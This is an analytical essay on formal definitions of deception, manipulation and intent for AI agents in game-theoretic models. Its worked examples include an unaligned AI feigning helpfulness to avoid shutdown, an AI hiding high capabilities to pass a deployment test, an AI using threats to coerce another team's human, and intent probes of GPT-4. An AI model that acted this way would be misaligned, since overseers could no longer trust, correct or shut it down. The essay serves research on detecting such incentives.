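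S has a signalling incentive. If S wrote "heads" every time, T's guess could no longer always match the coin, but if T saw the coin, it would guess correctly whatever S wrote. S has no deception incentive, because T already guesses as it would if it saw the coin. But S's policy isn't truthful under the definition, even though S has done all it can, because throwing the letter away is also a best response for the messenger, and T would then have to guess blindly.

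### Is truth best for the target?

In their second theorem, Ward and colleagues state that if S affects T's utility only through T's decision, then T gets its highest possible utility when S plays a truthful policy and T best responds. They conclude that deception can never leave T better off.

This is right for the shutdown game. If an aligned S helps with probability *a* and an unaligned S helps with probability *b*, T's best response earns it |*a* − *b*|. This value is 1 for the two truthful policies and less than 1 for every other policy. It is 0 when S always helps.

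The condition is presumably meant to be causal, requiring that S's action affect T's utility only through T's decision. Ward and colleagues justify it by pointing to the graph, where S's action has no other causal route to T's utility. As printed, however, the condition requires T's utility to be statistically independent of S's action given T's decision, and the shutdown game itself violates this. If S follows its type and T leaves it on regardless, T's payoff is V, which S's action reveals.

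#### The gap in the proof

The proof starts from a lemma about the value of information, which states that if S's policy is fixed, T can't do worse by observing V, because it can ignore V. The proof cites the first theorem at this step, but the step needs the lemma. If S's policy is truthful, T already acts as though it observed V, so it gains nothing by observing V.

This compares T with and without V *for one fixed policy of S*, but the theorem compares T's utility under different policies of S, which the proof never does.

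The gap matters when S knows something else that T would like to know. Let V and W be independent variables, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. S observes both and can send T one of two messages. T then makes two choices, D_1 and D_2, each 1 or −1, and gets

U_T = V·D_1 + 5·W·D_2.

If S reports V, T sets D_1 equal to V and earns 1 from the first term. T has no information about W, so the second term averages 0. If S reports W instead, T averages 0 from the first term and earns 5 from the second.

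| S's message | First term | Second term | T expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of V | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The value of W | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Reporting V is truthful about V, and S's message affects T's utility only through T's choices. T still does five times better when S reports W. The result would be the same if T's two choices were combined into a single decision with four options.

The example also tests the definition of deception. Suppose S has the same payoff as T, so it wants only what is good for T. At one equilibrium, S reports W, T sets D_2 to match, and D_1 is always 1. If S reported V instead, its payoff against T's current policy would fall to 0, and T's best response would be to set D_1 equal to V. S therefore has an incentive to influence D_1. If T observed V, this influence would disappear and T would choose D_1 differently. Under the definition, S therefore has an incentive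 to deceive T about V, even though it is using its one message in the way that helps T most.

#### The missing premise

Let u(σ) be the most that T can expect when S plays σ, and let u_V(σ) be the most it can expect if it also observes V. For a truthful policy τ and any other policy σ, the theorem needs the chain

u(σ) ≤ u_V(σ) = u_V(τ) = u(τ).

The lemma gives the inequality, and truthfulness gives the last equality. The middle equality is the missing premise that T's best achievable utility, once it observes V, does not depend on S's policy. In the example, u_V is 6 when S reports W and 1 when S reports V.

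The premise holds whenever T's payoff depends only on V and T's own decision, as in the shutdown game, because S then has nothing else useful to tell T. Counting the pair (V, W) as the variable in question would not rescue the theorem. S can't convey four possibilities with two messages, so it would have no truthful policy, and the theorem would not apply.

### Manipulation and cooperation

Ward builds two more concepts on the influence incentive. An agent has a *manipulation incentive* if it has an incentive to influence another player's action and this influence lowers that player's utility. If the influence raises it, the agent has a *cooperation incentive*. Neither concept depends on information, so both cover threats and bribes as well as lies.

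Ward's informal definition doesn't specify what T's utility must be lower than. The natural choice is T's utility in the comparison profile. In the shutdown game's main equilibrium, T's expected utility is 0, while under every witness it is |*a* − *b*| > 0, so S has a manipulation incentive. In the revealing/denying game, the same AI has a manipulation incentive when it withholds the report at a probability of 0.3 and a cooperation incentive when it reveals the report at 0.7.

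In other games, the answer depends on the witness. Suppose a manager picks a restaurant and a colleague then orders the best dish on the menu.

| Restaurant | Manager's payoff | Colleague's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2 | 2 |
| Thai | 1 | 3 |
| Burger bar | 0 | 1 |

The manager picks the Italian restaurant. Neither alternative, the Thai restaurant or the burger bar, is a best response, and either would have changed the colleague's order. The manager's choice leaves the colleague worse off than the Thai restaurant would have, but better off than the burger bar would have. The manager therefore has both a manipulation incentive and a cooperation incentive over the colleague's order. Fixing a baseline policy would settle which one applies, as it would for influence incentives in general. Even then, choosing the Italian restaurant over the Thai one is hardly manipulation in the ordinary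 sense.

Ward's earlier definition, from a 2021 talk, was closer to the ordinary sense of manipulation in one respect, because the manipulator had to have something to gain from the target's decision. It required a control incentive over that decision, meaning a path from the manipulator's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward. It also required a path from the manipulator's decision to the target's reward, which could rise or fall. The 2022 version drops the manipulator's gain and requires harm to the target.

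### The vaccine game

Ward's main example concerns reward learning, in which an AI infers its goal from human feedback because the goal is too complicated to write down. Researchers had already studied the danger that an AI might manipulate the person who teaches it. Ward considers the danger that, when there are several AIs, one might manipulate the person who teaches another, to change the goal that the other AI learns.

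In the vaccine game, there are two teams, M (for manipulator) and T (for target), each with one human and one AI. There are also two types of vaccine. Team *j*'s reward, as Ward defines it, is

R_j = θ_j·N_1 + (1 − θ_j)·N_2,

where N_1 and N_2 are the numbers of each type created, and θ_j, between 0 and 1, measures how much the team's human prefers type 1. Each human knows their own θ, but their AI doesn't. The humans state which type they prefer, and then each AI makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. M's AI can also commit to destroying all the vaccines if T's human doesn't comply with its demands.

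The formula counts every vaccine created, so M cares what T's AI makes. Suppose θ_M is 0.8 and θ_T is 0.2, and that giving in to the threat means falsely claiming to prefer type 1.

| Outcome | Type 1 | Type 2 | M's reward | T's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both humans answer truthfully | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| T's human gives in | 180 | 0 | 144 | 36 |
| M's AI carries out the threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
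| Both AIs make 50 of each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

T's human does best by giving in, which yields 36 instead of 0. M's AI then gains 54 from the threat and T loses 54. The threat works only because M's AI can commit to it in advance, since M would also lose everything if the AI carried it out. In an online version of the example, M's AI poisons T's human instead, so the human gives no feedback.

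If M's AI made no threat, it would not be playing a best response, and T's human would answer truthfully. M's AI therefore has an influence incentive over the answer. This is a manipulation incentive because T gets 36 instead of 90.

#### What manipulation hides

Manipulation also makes the human's behaviour less informative. If M's AI forces every human on team T to ask for type 1, T's AI learns nothing from a request for type 1. Ward states the general result as a theorem. If a manipulator can make a target follow any policy, and the manipulator's choice of policy doesn't depend on what the target is like, then nobody can learn anything about the target's preferences from its behaviour.

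Ward notes that an observer who knows how the manipulator treats different targets can still learn something, for instance if some targets are easier to push into particular policies than others. He adds that the problem arises even without manipulation, as long as the observer doesn't know whether the target is being manipulated. That seems too strong if it means *all* the information is lost. Suppose T's AI thinks there is an even chance that someone has forced its human to ask for type 1. A request for type 1 is then weak evidence of the human's real preference, but a request for type 2 still reveals it.

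### The shared value prior

As a remedy, Ward proposes that AIs assume humans want similar things, an assumption he calls the *shared value prior*. In the vaccine game, this means that θ_M and θ_T differ by less than a small ε. M's AI can then learn about its own human from what T's human says, so it has a reason to listen instead of interfering. Ward's general principle is that an agent will manipulate another's action if doing so is worth more to it than observing what the action would have been.

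He states that an ε of at most 1/18 is enough to make manipulation suboptimal for M. He doesn't derive the figure, but it follows from the rewards. For a human with preference θ, one AI's output is worth:

- 90θ if it makes 90 of type 1
- 90(1 − θ) if it makes 90 of type 2
- 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 if it makes 50 of each

Making 50 of each is therefore best if both 90θ and 90(1 − θ) are below 50, which means that θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, or within 1/18 of 1/2.

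When the humans favour different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other is below it, so each is closer to 1/2 than to the other. If they differ by less than 1/18, both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, and 50 of each type is best for both humans. The AIs can work this out just from hearing the humans name different types.

If ε were larger, the AIs couldn't be certain. For instance, if θ_M were 0.58 and θ_T were 0.49, M's human would get 52.2 from 90 of type 1. But an AI that maximises expected reward doesn't need certainty. Suppose all the pairs that lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and differ by less than ε are equally likely. Each θ is then ε/3 from 1/2 on average, so the expected value of 90 of the preferred type is 45 + 30ε, which is less than 50 for any ε below 1/6.

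#### Does it stop the threat?

Whether M's AI should then drop the threat also depends on what T's AI will make. If both AIs use the shared value prior and the humans disagree, each makes 50 of each type, and M gets 100. No threat could improve on this, because M values every other batch at less than 50.

If only M's AI uses the prior, the result is less secure. T's AI will respond to a request for type 2 by making 90 of type 2. Suppose θ_M is 0.54 and θ_T is 0.49. Without a threat, M gets 91.4, with 50 from its own AI and 41.4 from T's. With a threat that leads each AI to make 90 of type 1, M gets 97.2. If θ_M is 0.51 instead, M gets 94.1 without the threat and 91.8 with it. M's AI doesn't know which case it is in, so its choice depends on the probability it assigns to each.

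Ward says that M's AI has an incentive to cooperate with the targets under the shared value prior. The formal definition supports this, but only in a weak sense. Once the threat is no longer worthwhile, making it becomes a non-best response that would change what T's human says. M's AI therefore still has an influence incentive over the answer, which counts as a cooperation incentive because T is better off without the threat. By the same reasoning, a mugger who decides that a robbery isn't worth the risk has an incentive to cooperate with the passer-by.

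### Is the remedy temporary?

Ward lists several drawbacks of the shared value prior. Even with the prior, influence may be worth more than observation. Some manipulation is also informative, since whether someone gives in to a threat reveals something about their preferences. An AI that values another human's answers might interrogate that person to extract as much information as possible. Finally, the assumption that humans want similar things may be false, which could lead to coordination failures.

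In the vaccine game, a false assumption happens to do no harm when both AIs share it. With θ_M at 0.8 and θ_T at 0.2, the AIs would wrongly infer that both humans were nearly indifferent and make 50 of each type. Each team would get 100 instead of the 90 it gets when both AIs follow their own humans. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team gains by making 90 of its favourite type but both lose when both do it. The false prior avoids that loss by misinforming the AIs, but this isn't reliable, since an AI that discovered its human's real preference would go back to making 90 of one type.

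Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's post, objected that the prior is a temporary solution at best, because an AI will eventually learn all it can about its reward, stop needing the other human's answers, and start manipulating. Shah was already wary of building potentially false assumptions into AI systems, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a benefit that doesn't last.

The objection resembles a known problem with using an AI's uncertainty about its goal to keep it under human control. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, if people know something about an AI's true goal that it doesn't, the AI has a reason to let them shut it down, but it would do even better to learn the goal by observing them.

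How much the objection matters in the vaccine game depends on whether the assumption is true. If the humans' preferences differ by less than 1/18, the teams have little to gain from conflict even when the AIs know everything. Whatever batch T's AI chooses for its own human, M could gain less than 5 by making it choose another. As Shah says, the prior's other benefit is lost because M's AI no longer wants to listen, but by then M has little reason to manipulate anyone. Shah's two worries are worst in combination, because if the assumption is false, M's AI may discover that θ_M is 0.8 and that a threat would gain it 54.

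In reply, Ward agreed that both problems were real and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior. He suggested that an AI might stay uncertain for longer if its human were also uncertain, or if the model allowed preferences to change over time or between contexts. He still thought the prior was the right *type* of solution, an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation. But he had struggled to think of anything more robust, and expected that agents in a world with many powerful actors would have incentives to manipulate one another.

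## What an influence incentive shows about intent

In the game SmartVault, which Ward and colleagues adapted from an example by Paul Christiano, an AI leaves a human uninformed even though it gains nothing from the human's ignorance. A diamond is equally likely to be in a vault or missing, and the AI, S, knows which. S can either predict the diamond's location accurately, for example in coordinates too precise for the human, T, to understand, or simply say "diamond" or "no diamond". T hears S's message and guesses whether the diamond is in the vault. S gets 1 for the accurate prediction and 0 for either plain statement, while T gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

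At every equilibrium, S makes the accurate prediction. T learns nothing from it, so T is right half the time however it guesses. If S truthfully said "diamond" or "no diamond" instead, S would earn 0 rather than 1, and T would always guess correctly. S therefore has an incentive to influence T's guess. If T could see into the vault, it would guess correctly whatever S did, so S also has an incentive to deceive T.

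If T guesses by tossing a fair coin, S has the deception incentive only if we compare values rather than distributions. S has the influence incentive under either comparison. If S said "diamond" whenever the diamond was there and also half the time when it wasn't, T would do best to believe S, and would guess "diamond" three-quarters of the time rather than half.

T's guess has no effect on S's payoff, while T's decision in the shutdown game changes S's payoff by 20. Yet S has "an incentive to deceive" in both games.

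### Why the 2022 definition leaves out intention

Ward and colleagues left beliefs and intentions out of their definition because people disagree about whether AI systems have either. They took some inspiration from a similar definition by Zachary Kenton and others.

They acknowledge that their definition includes side effects, and give SmartVault as an example. They call this generality "both a strength and a weakness". Showing that a system has no deception incentive in this broad sense rules out many kinds of deception at once. But a narrower definition would describe more precisely what an agent is doing, and many philosophers hold that deceit must be intentional.

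One suggestion is that deception might count as intentional if the influence comes from a control incentive, and unintentional if it is a side effect. This would separate the two games, since S has an instrumental control incentive on T's decision in the shutdown game but not in SmartVault. However, the coffee robot also has such an incentive on its battery, and it would be odd to say the robot intends to drain it.

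### Intention as a reason for acting

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in 1990 as "choice with commitment", and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses their definition. The primer also notes that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) points out that Cohen and Levesque's framework can't represent an agent's utility or what would have happened otherwise, and offers a definition that uses both.

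Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that effect. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They would still have pulled it if the one person were going to survive. But if the five were going to be safe anyway, and pulling the lever took a little effort, they would have left it alone. They therefore intend to save the five but not to kill the one.

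To apply the definition to an action *a*, one first chooses a *reference set* of alternative actions. The test then has three steps:

1. Calculate the agent's expected utility from *a*.
2. Choose a set of variables. For each alternative, calculate the expected utility if the agent took it but those variables kept the values that *a* would have given them.
3. Check whether the best alternative is now at least as good as *a*. If it is, and no smaller set of variables would have been enough, the agent intends to affect every variable in the set.

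The test uses sets of variables because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb and gains 50 from Rufus's death and 50 from Sibella's. If either gain is reason enough to plant it, he would still do so if one of the deaths were guaranteed anyway. He wouldn't if both were guaranteed, so he intends to affect both. If he gains only from Rufus's death, guaranteeing that death would be enough to stop him, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

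An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it actually takes. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to *bring about* a value only if it is the best one the agent thinks the action might produce.

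### Intending particular outcomes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, argue that this last condition gives the wrong answer in some cases. They imagine a recommender system that shows a user comedy, drama or something addictive, and gets a reward if the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best outcome for the recommender. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, although it can't cause this. Under the same definition, it doesn't intend to keep an awake user watching, even though it chose the content for that purpose.

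The 2024 definition instead applies to outcomes in particular settings of the exogenous variables. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from the reference set. Let Y be a set of variables, with a set of settings for each. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in those settings if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y keeping its values under π in those settings)

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy the inequality. In other words, if these outcomes were going to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to π̂.

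Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. In some settings the signal never arrives, and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it enters the minefield, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

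The graphical test for intent is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, but the two concepts can differ within a model. The coffee robot gains 3 for the coffee and loses 1 for the drained battery, so fetching earns it 2. If the battery were going to drain anyway, waiting would earn it −1, so it would still fetch the coffee. It therefore doesn't intend to drain its battery. If the coffee were going to arrive anyway, waiting would earn it 3, so it would wait, which means it does intend to get the coffee.

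### Applying the test to the games

The 2024 definition covers one agent making one decision. The simplest way to use it in a game is to hold the other players' policies fixed. In the main equilibrium of the shutdown game, where T copies S's action, S gets 10 by always helping and would get 1 by helping only when aligned. But if S were sure to stay on, it would get 11 by helping only when aligned, because either type could then do what it liked. Since 11 is more than 10, S intends to stay on.

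The other alternatives give different answers.

| Alternative policy for S | S's utility if T copies | S's utility if it is sure to stay on | When S intends to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only if aligned | 1 | 11 | When unaligned |
| Never help | −10 | 10 | Always |
| Help only if unaligned | −1 | 9 | Never |

In the first row, an aligned S would stay on even without a guarantee, because it helps under both policies. S needs the guarantee only in the unaligned setting, so it intends to stay on only there. This fits the ordinary meaning of intention, because an aligned S would have helped anyway. In the second row, S needs the guarantee in both settings, and its utility then equals its equilibrium utility, which is enough to meet the condition. In the third row, each type has to do what it dislikes, so the policy is unattractive even with a guarantee.

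In SmartVault, a truthful plain statement gives S a payoff of 0 instead of 1. S would still get 0 if T were going to guess as it does at equilibrium anyway, so S doesn't intend T's confusion. The conclusion is the same for any other alternative, because no path leads from T's guess to S's payoff.

S's intent is less obvious in the revealing/denying game. If the chance of an attack is 0.3, S gets 1 by withholding the report and would get 0.4 by revealing it, because T would launch a strike whenever the report predicted an attack. If T held back in those cases anyway, S would also get 1 by revealing it. So S intends to prevent a launch when the report predicts an attack, even though S can't read the report and doesn't know when it predicts one.

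### Intention without an influence incentive

For a single agent playing an optimal policy, every intended effect comes with an influence incentive if we compare values under shared randomness. Suppose the agent intends an outcome relative to π̂. Then π̂ must be worse than the agent's actual policy, because otherwise the agent would be willing to switch without a guarantee of the outcome. The outcome must also differ under π̂ in the relevant settings, because otherwise there would be no need to guarantee it. So π̂ is a non-best response that changes the variable, which makes it a witness for an influence incentive.

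In a game, this argument can fail because the other players adapt. Suppose a doorman admits only visitors who wear a tie, although he gets the same payoff whomever he admits. A visitor gains 10 from entering and loses 1 by wearing a tie. At equilibrium, the visitor wears a tie and gets 9. If entry were certain, the visitor would get 10 by not wearing a tie, so the visitor intends to get in.

Under Definition 4, however, the visitor has no incentive to influence the doorman's decision. If the visitor came without a tie, admitting everyone would be a best response for the doorman, so the "every" clause rules the witness out. The influence incentive misses this case, where the visitor dresses to get past the doorman, because the doorman enforces the rule out of habit.

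The difference comes from how each test treats the other players. The intention test holds the doorman's policy fixed, as the visitor presumably does when deciding what to wear, while Definition 4 allows the doorman any best response to the new policy. So an analyst can't find all of an agent's intended effects by listing its influence incentives and removing the side effects.

### Experiments on trained systems

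The definition of intention depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility, which are hard to observe in an AI system. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define a behavioural version. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when an observer fixes that outcome, and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would produce the change.

This provably matches the original definition under two assumptions. The system must choose an optimal policy after every possible intervention, and it must prefer its current policy to the alternative only when the current policy earns strictly more.

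Ward, MacDermott and colleagues first apply the test to earlier work on CoinRun, a video game in which a player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, usually at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers had found that an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. It kept running to the end even with the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect the coin, so it passed the test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues note that checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible, so the first agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

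They then tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that fixed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

| Prompt | Outcome fixed | What GPT-4 did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| User may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Switched from telling the user to call for help to recommending aspirin | Intended the user to get help |
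| GPT-4 must get the user to say "banana" | User says "banana" | Stopped hinting | Intended |
| Same goal | User says "apple" | Kept hinting at a banana | Not intended |
| Same goal, but the user has to say "monkey" first | User says "monkey" | Moved on to "banana" | Intended as a means |
| User wants a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | User already knows how to make it | Switched from translating to refusing | Intended the user to learn how, if taken at face value |

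These are demonstrations, with one example exchange per condition and no sample sizes or success rates. They show how to apply the test, but not how often GPT-4 would pass it. Newer models may behave differently.

The last row is the most informative because its verdict is doubtful. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional.

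The same problem affects the heart attack example. The news that an ambulance is coming guarantees help, but it also changes what advice is sensible. A better experiment would add a control prompt. For instance, the prompt could name the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name rather than the guarantee would explain the change.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a language model understands what its user wants. A model passes if it gives the same distribution of responses to prompts that express the same intent in different words, and different distributions when the intent changes. The test doesn't measure the model's own aims, but its method could improve the GPT-4 tests. Repeating each prompt in several wordings would show whether a guarantee changes the replies more than rewording does.

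### Deception that requires intention and belief

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, defines deception as requiring both intention and belief. If the deceiver must intend the other player's mistake, such a definition excludes SmartVault, because S doesn't intend to affect T's guess.

The shutdown game meets the intention requirement. Compared with a policy of helping only when aligned, S intends to stay on when it is unaligned, which is exactly when T would have shut it down if T had known S was unaligned.

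The belief requirement is harder to apply. When S always helps, T correctly thinks that S is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. If a belief is a probability, T is uncertain but not mistaken. But if believing something means acting as one would after observing it, T falsely believes that an unaligned S is aligned, because T leaves S on, as it would after observing that S was aligned. Whether S deceives T in this sense therefore depends on what counts as a belief.

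The requirement also matters in the revealing/denying game. When S withholds a report that predicts an attack, T holds back as though no attack were coming. S intends this, but S knows no more about the attack than T does. If a deceiver has to disbelieve what it leads others to believe, S doesn't deceive T. Under the 2022 definition, S still has an incentive to deceive T in the equilibria where T would respond sensibly to a report.

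### Choosing between influence and intention

The main advantage of the influence incentive is that an analyst can use it without making claims about an AI's mind. An analyst can also use it to find harm that the AI doesn't intend. In SmartVault, T is right only half the time when it could be right every time, and T's loss is the same whether or not S intended it. Someone who has to certify that an AI keeps people well informed should therefore look for unintended effects as well as intended ones.

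Ward, MacDermott and colleagues' definition covers *direct* intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. Criminal lawyers also recognise *indirect* intent, which includes almost certain side effects of what the agent wants. For example, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends to kill the people on board. If S knew that T couldn't understand its coordinates, T's confusion might count as indirectly intended.

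Intention matters more when we want to predict what an AI will do after we try to fix the problem. If someone gave T a tool to translate the coordinates in SmartVault, S would keep making accurate predictions, and T would guess correctly. S would have no reason to interfere with the tool, whereas in the shutdown game an unaligned S would have a reason to interfere with any tool that revealed its type. The two deception incentives therefore need different remedies, although they are the same under the 2022 definition.

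One drawback is that whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which the agent's action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which gives him a utility of 5, and working lowers his utility by 1. The first job also impresses his girlfriend, which adds 3, while the second pleases his parents, which adds 2. He takes the first job, for a total of 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because he would give up the job only if both were guaranteed without it. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

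They think the reference set should usually include a natural default, such as doing nothing, or whatever would be appropriate from some relevant point of view. They accept that people may disagree about the right model.

In the recommender example, the choice of comparison policy can remove the intention. Compared with always showing comedy, a recommender that shows addictive content intends to keep drama lovers watching. But we would most want to compare it with the helpful policy of showing what the user prefers, and then it intends nothing. When the user is awake, the helpful policy keeps them watching just as well as addictive content does, so the recommender would be willing to switch to it without any guarantee about the outcome.

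Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only one variable for both, the person intends his death. A similar question arises in the shutdown game if an analyst adds a variable for T's beliefs.

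For some purposes, neither intention nor an influence incentive is needed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a *degree of blameworthiness*, which covers unintended outcomes. It starts from how much more likely the agent's action made a bad outcome than an alternative would have, then reduces this if the alternative was costly:

blame = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

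Here N is a number larger than any action's cost, and a larger N gives less weight to costs. In SmartVault, the accurate prediction makes a wrong guess 50 percentage points more likely than a truthful statement that T believes would. If we count S's lost reward of 1 as the extra cost and set N to 10, S's blame for a wrong guess is 0.5 × 9/10 = 0.45. Unlike an influence incentive, this measure of blame depends on how much difference the agent made, but someone has to choose N.

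### From the model to a trained system

All these conclusions are about players in a model, whose payoffs and beliefs are given. A trained AI's beliefs about its situation may differ from those in the model. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends influence diagrams so that each player can have its own model of the game, including its own view of what the other players believe.

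In the main example, a human tests an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low capabilities. The AI's payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not, while the human's payoff for not deploying it is 0. The human wants to know whether the AI is honest, but the AI thinks it is being tested for dangerous capabilities.

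| | Human's model, which is correct | AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the human see the AI's capabilities? | Yes | No, only its report |
| Human's payoff from deploying the AI | 1 if honest, −5 if dishonest | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |
| AI's policy at equilibrium | Report truthfully | Always report low |
| Human's policy at equilibrium | Deploy if the report is true | Deploy if the report is low |

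Each player follows its own model, so the AI always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it only if its capabilities really are low. A highly capable AI therefore hides its capabilities and fails the test. As Foxabbott and colleagues point out, these strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium in either player's model.

Definition 4 applies only at an equilibrium, so we can't use it to assess what actually happens. We can apply it to each model separately, but the results conflict. In the AI's model, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its capabilities, because a human who could see them would refuse to deploy a highly capable AI. The AI has no such incentive in the human's model, because there the human can already see its capabilities.

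The intention test uses the AI's own model, where truthful reporting would earn it 0.8 instead of 1. If deployment were certain, truthful reporting would also earn 1. The AI therefore intends to get deployed when its capabilities are high, even though its plan fails.

Foxabbott and colleagues also argue that Nash equilibrium is unsuitable when players have different models, because it lets a player expect others to act in ways that are irrational under those others' own models. They propose an alternative for players who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. At the bottom level, a player treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and at each higher level, players best respond to the level below. To use influence incentives in such games, an analyst would have to specify whose model determines the other players' best responses.

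A trained system may also have different goals from the ones in the diagram. A designer drawing a diagram for CoinRun would naturally include a payoff for collecting the coin. That diagram would have predicted the first agent's behaviour in training, where the coin was always at the end of the level, but not its behaviour when the coin was somewhere else.

Even if the payoffs are right, training need not lead to the equilibrium in the model. Suppose that while S was learning to play the shutdown game, the people training it always left it on. S would do best by following its type, which would get it 11 every time. This isn't an equilibrium, because T could do better by copying S's action. But S would have no reason to learn anything else until T changed its policy. The finding that S has an incentive to deceive T when S always helps would then describe something S might learn later, not something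 it had already learned.

Researchers could adapt the behavioural test to find out what a particular system has learned. If an AI helps people, they could tell it that it will be kept running no matter what it does, then see whether it stops helping. If it stops, that is some evidence that it was helping in order to be kept running. If it keeps helping, it may have had other reasons to help, or it may not have believed the researchers.
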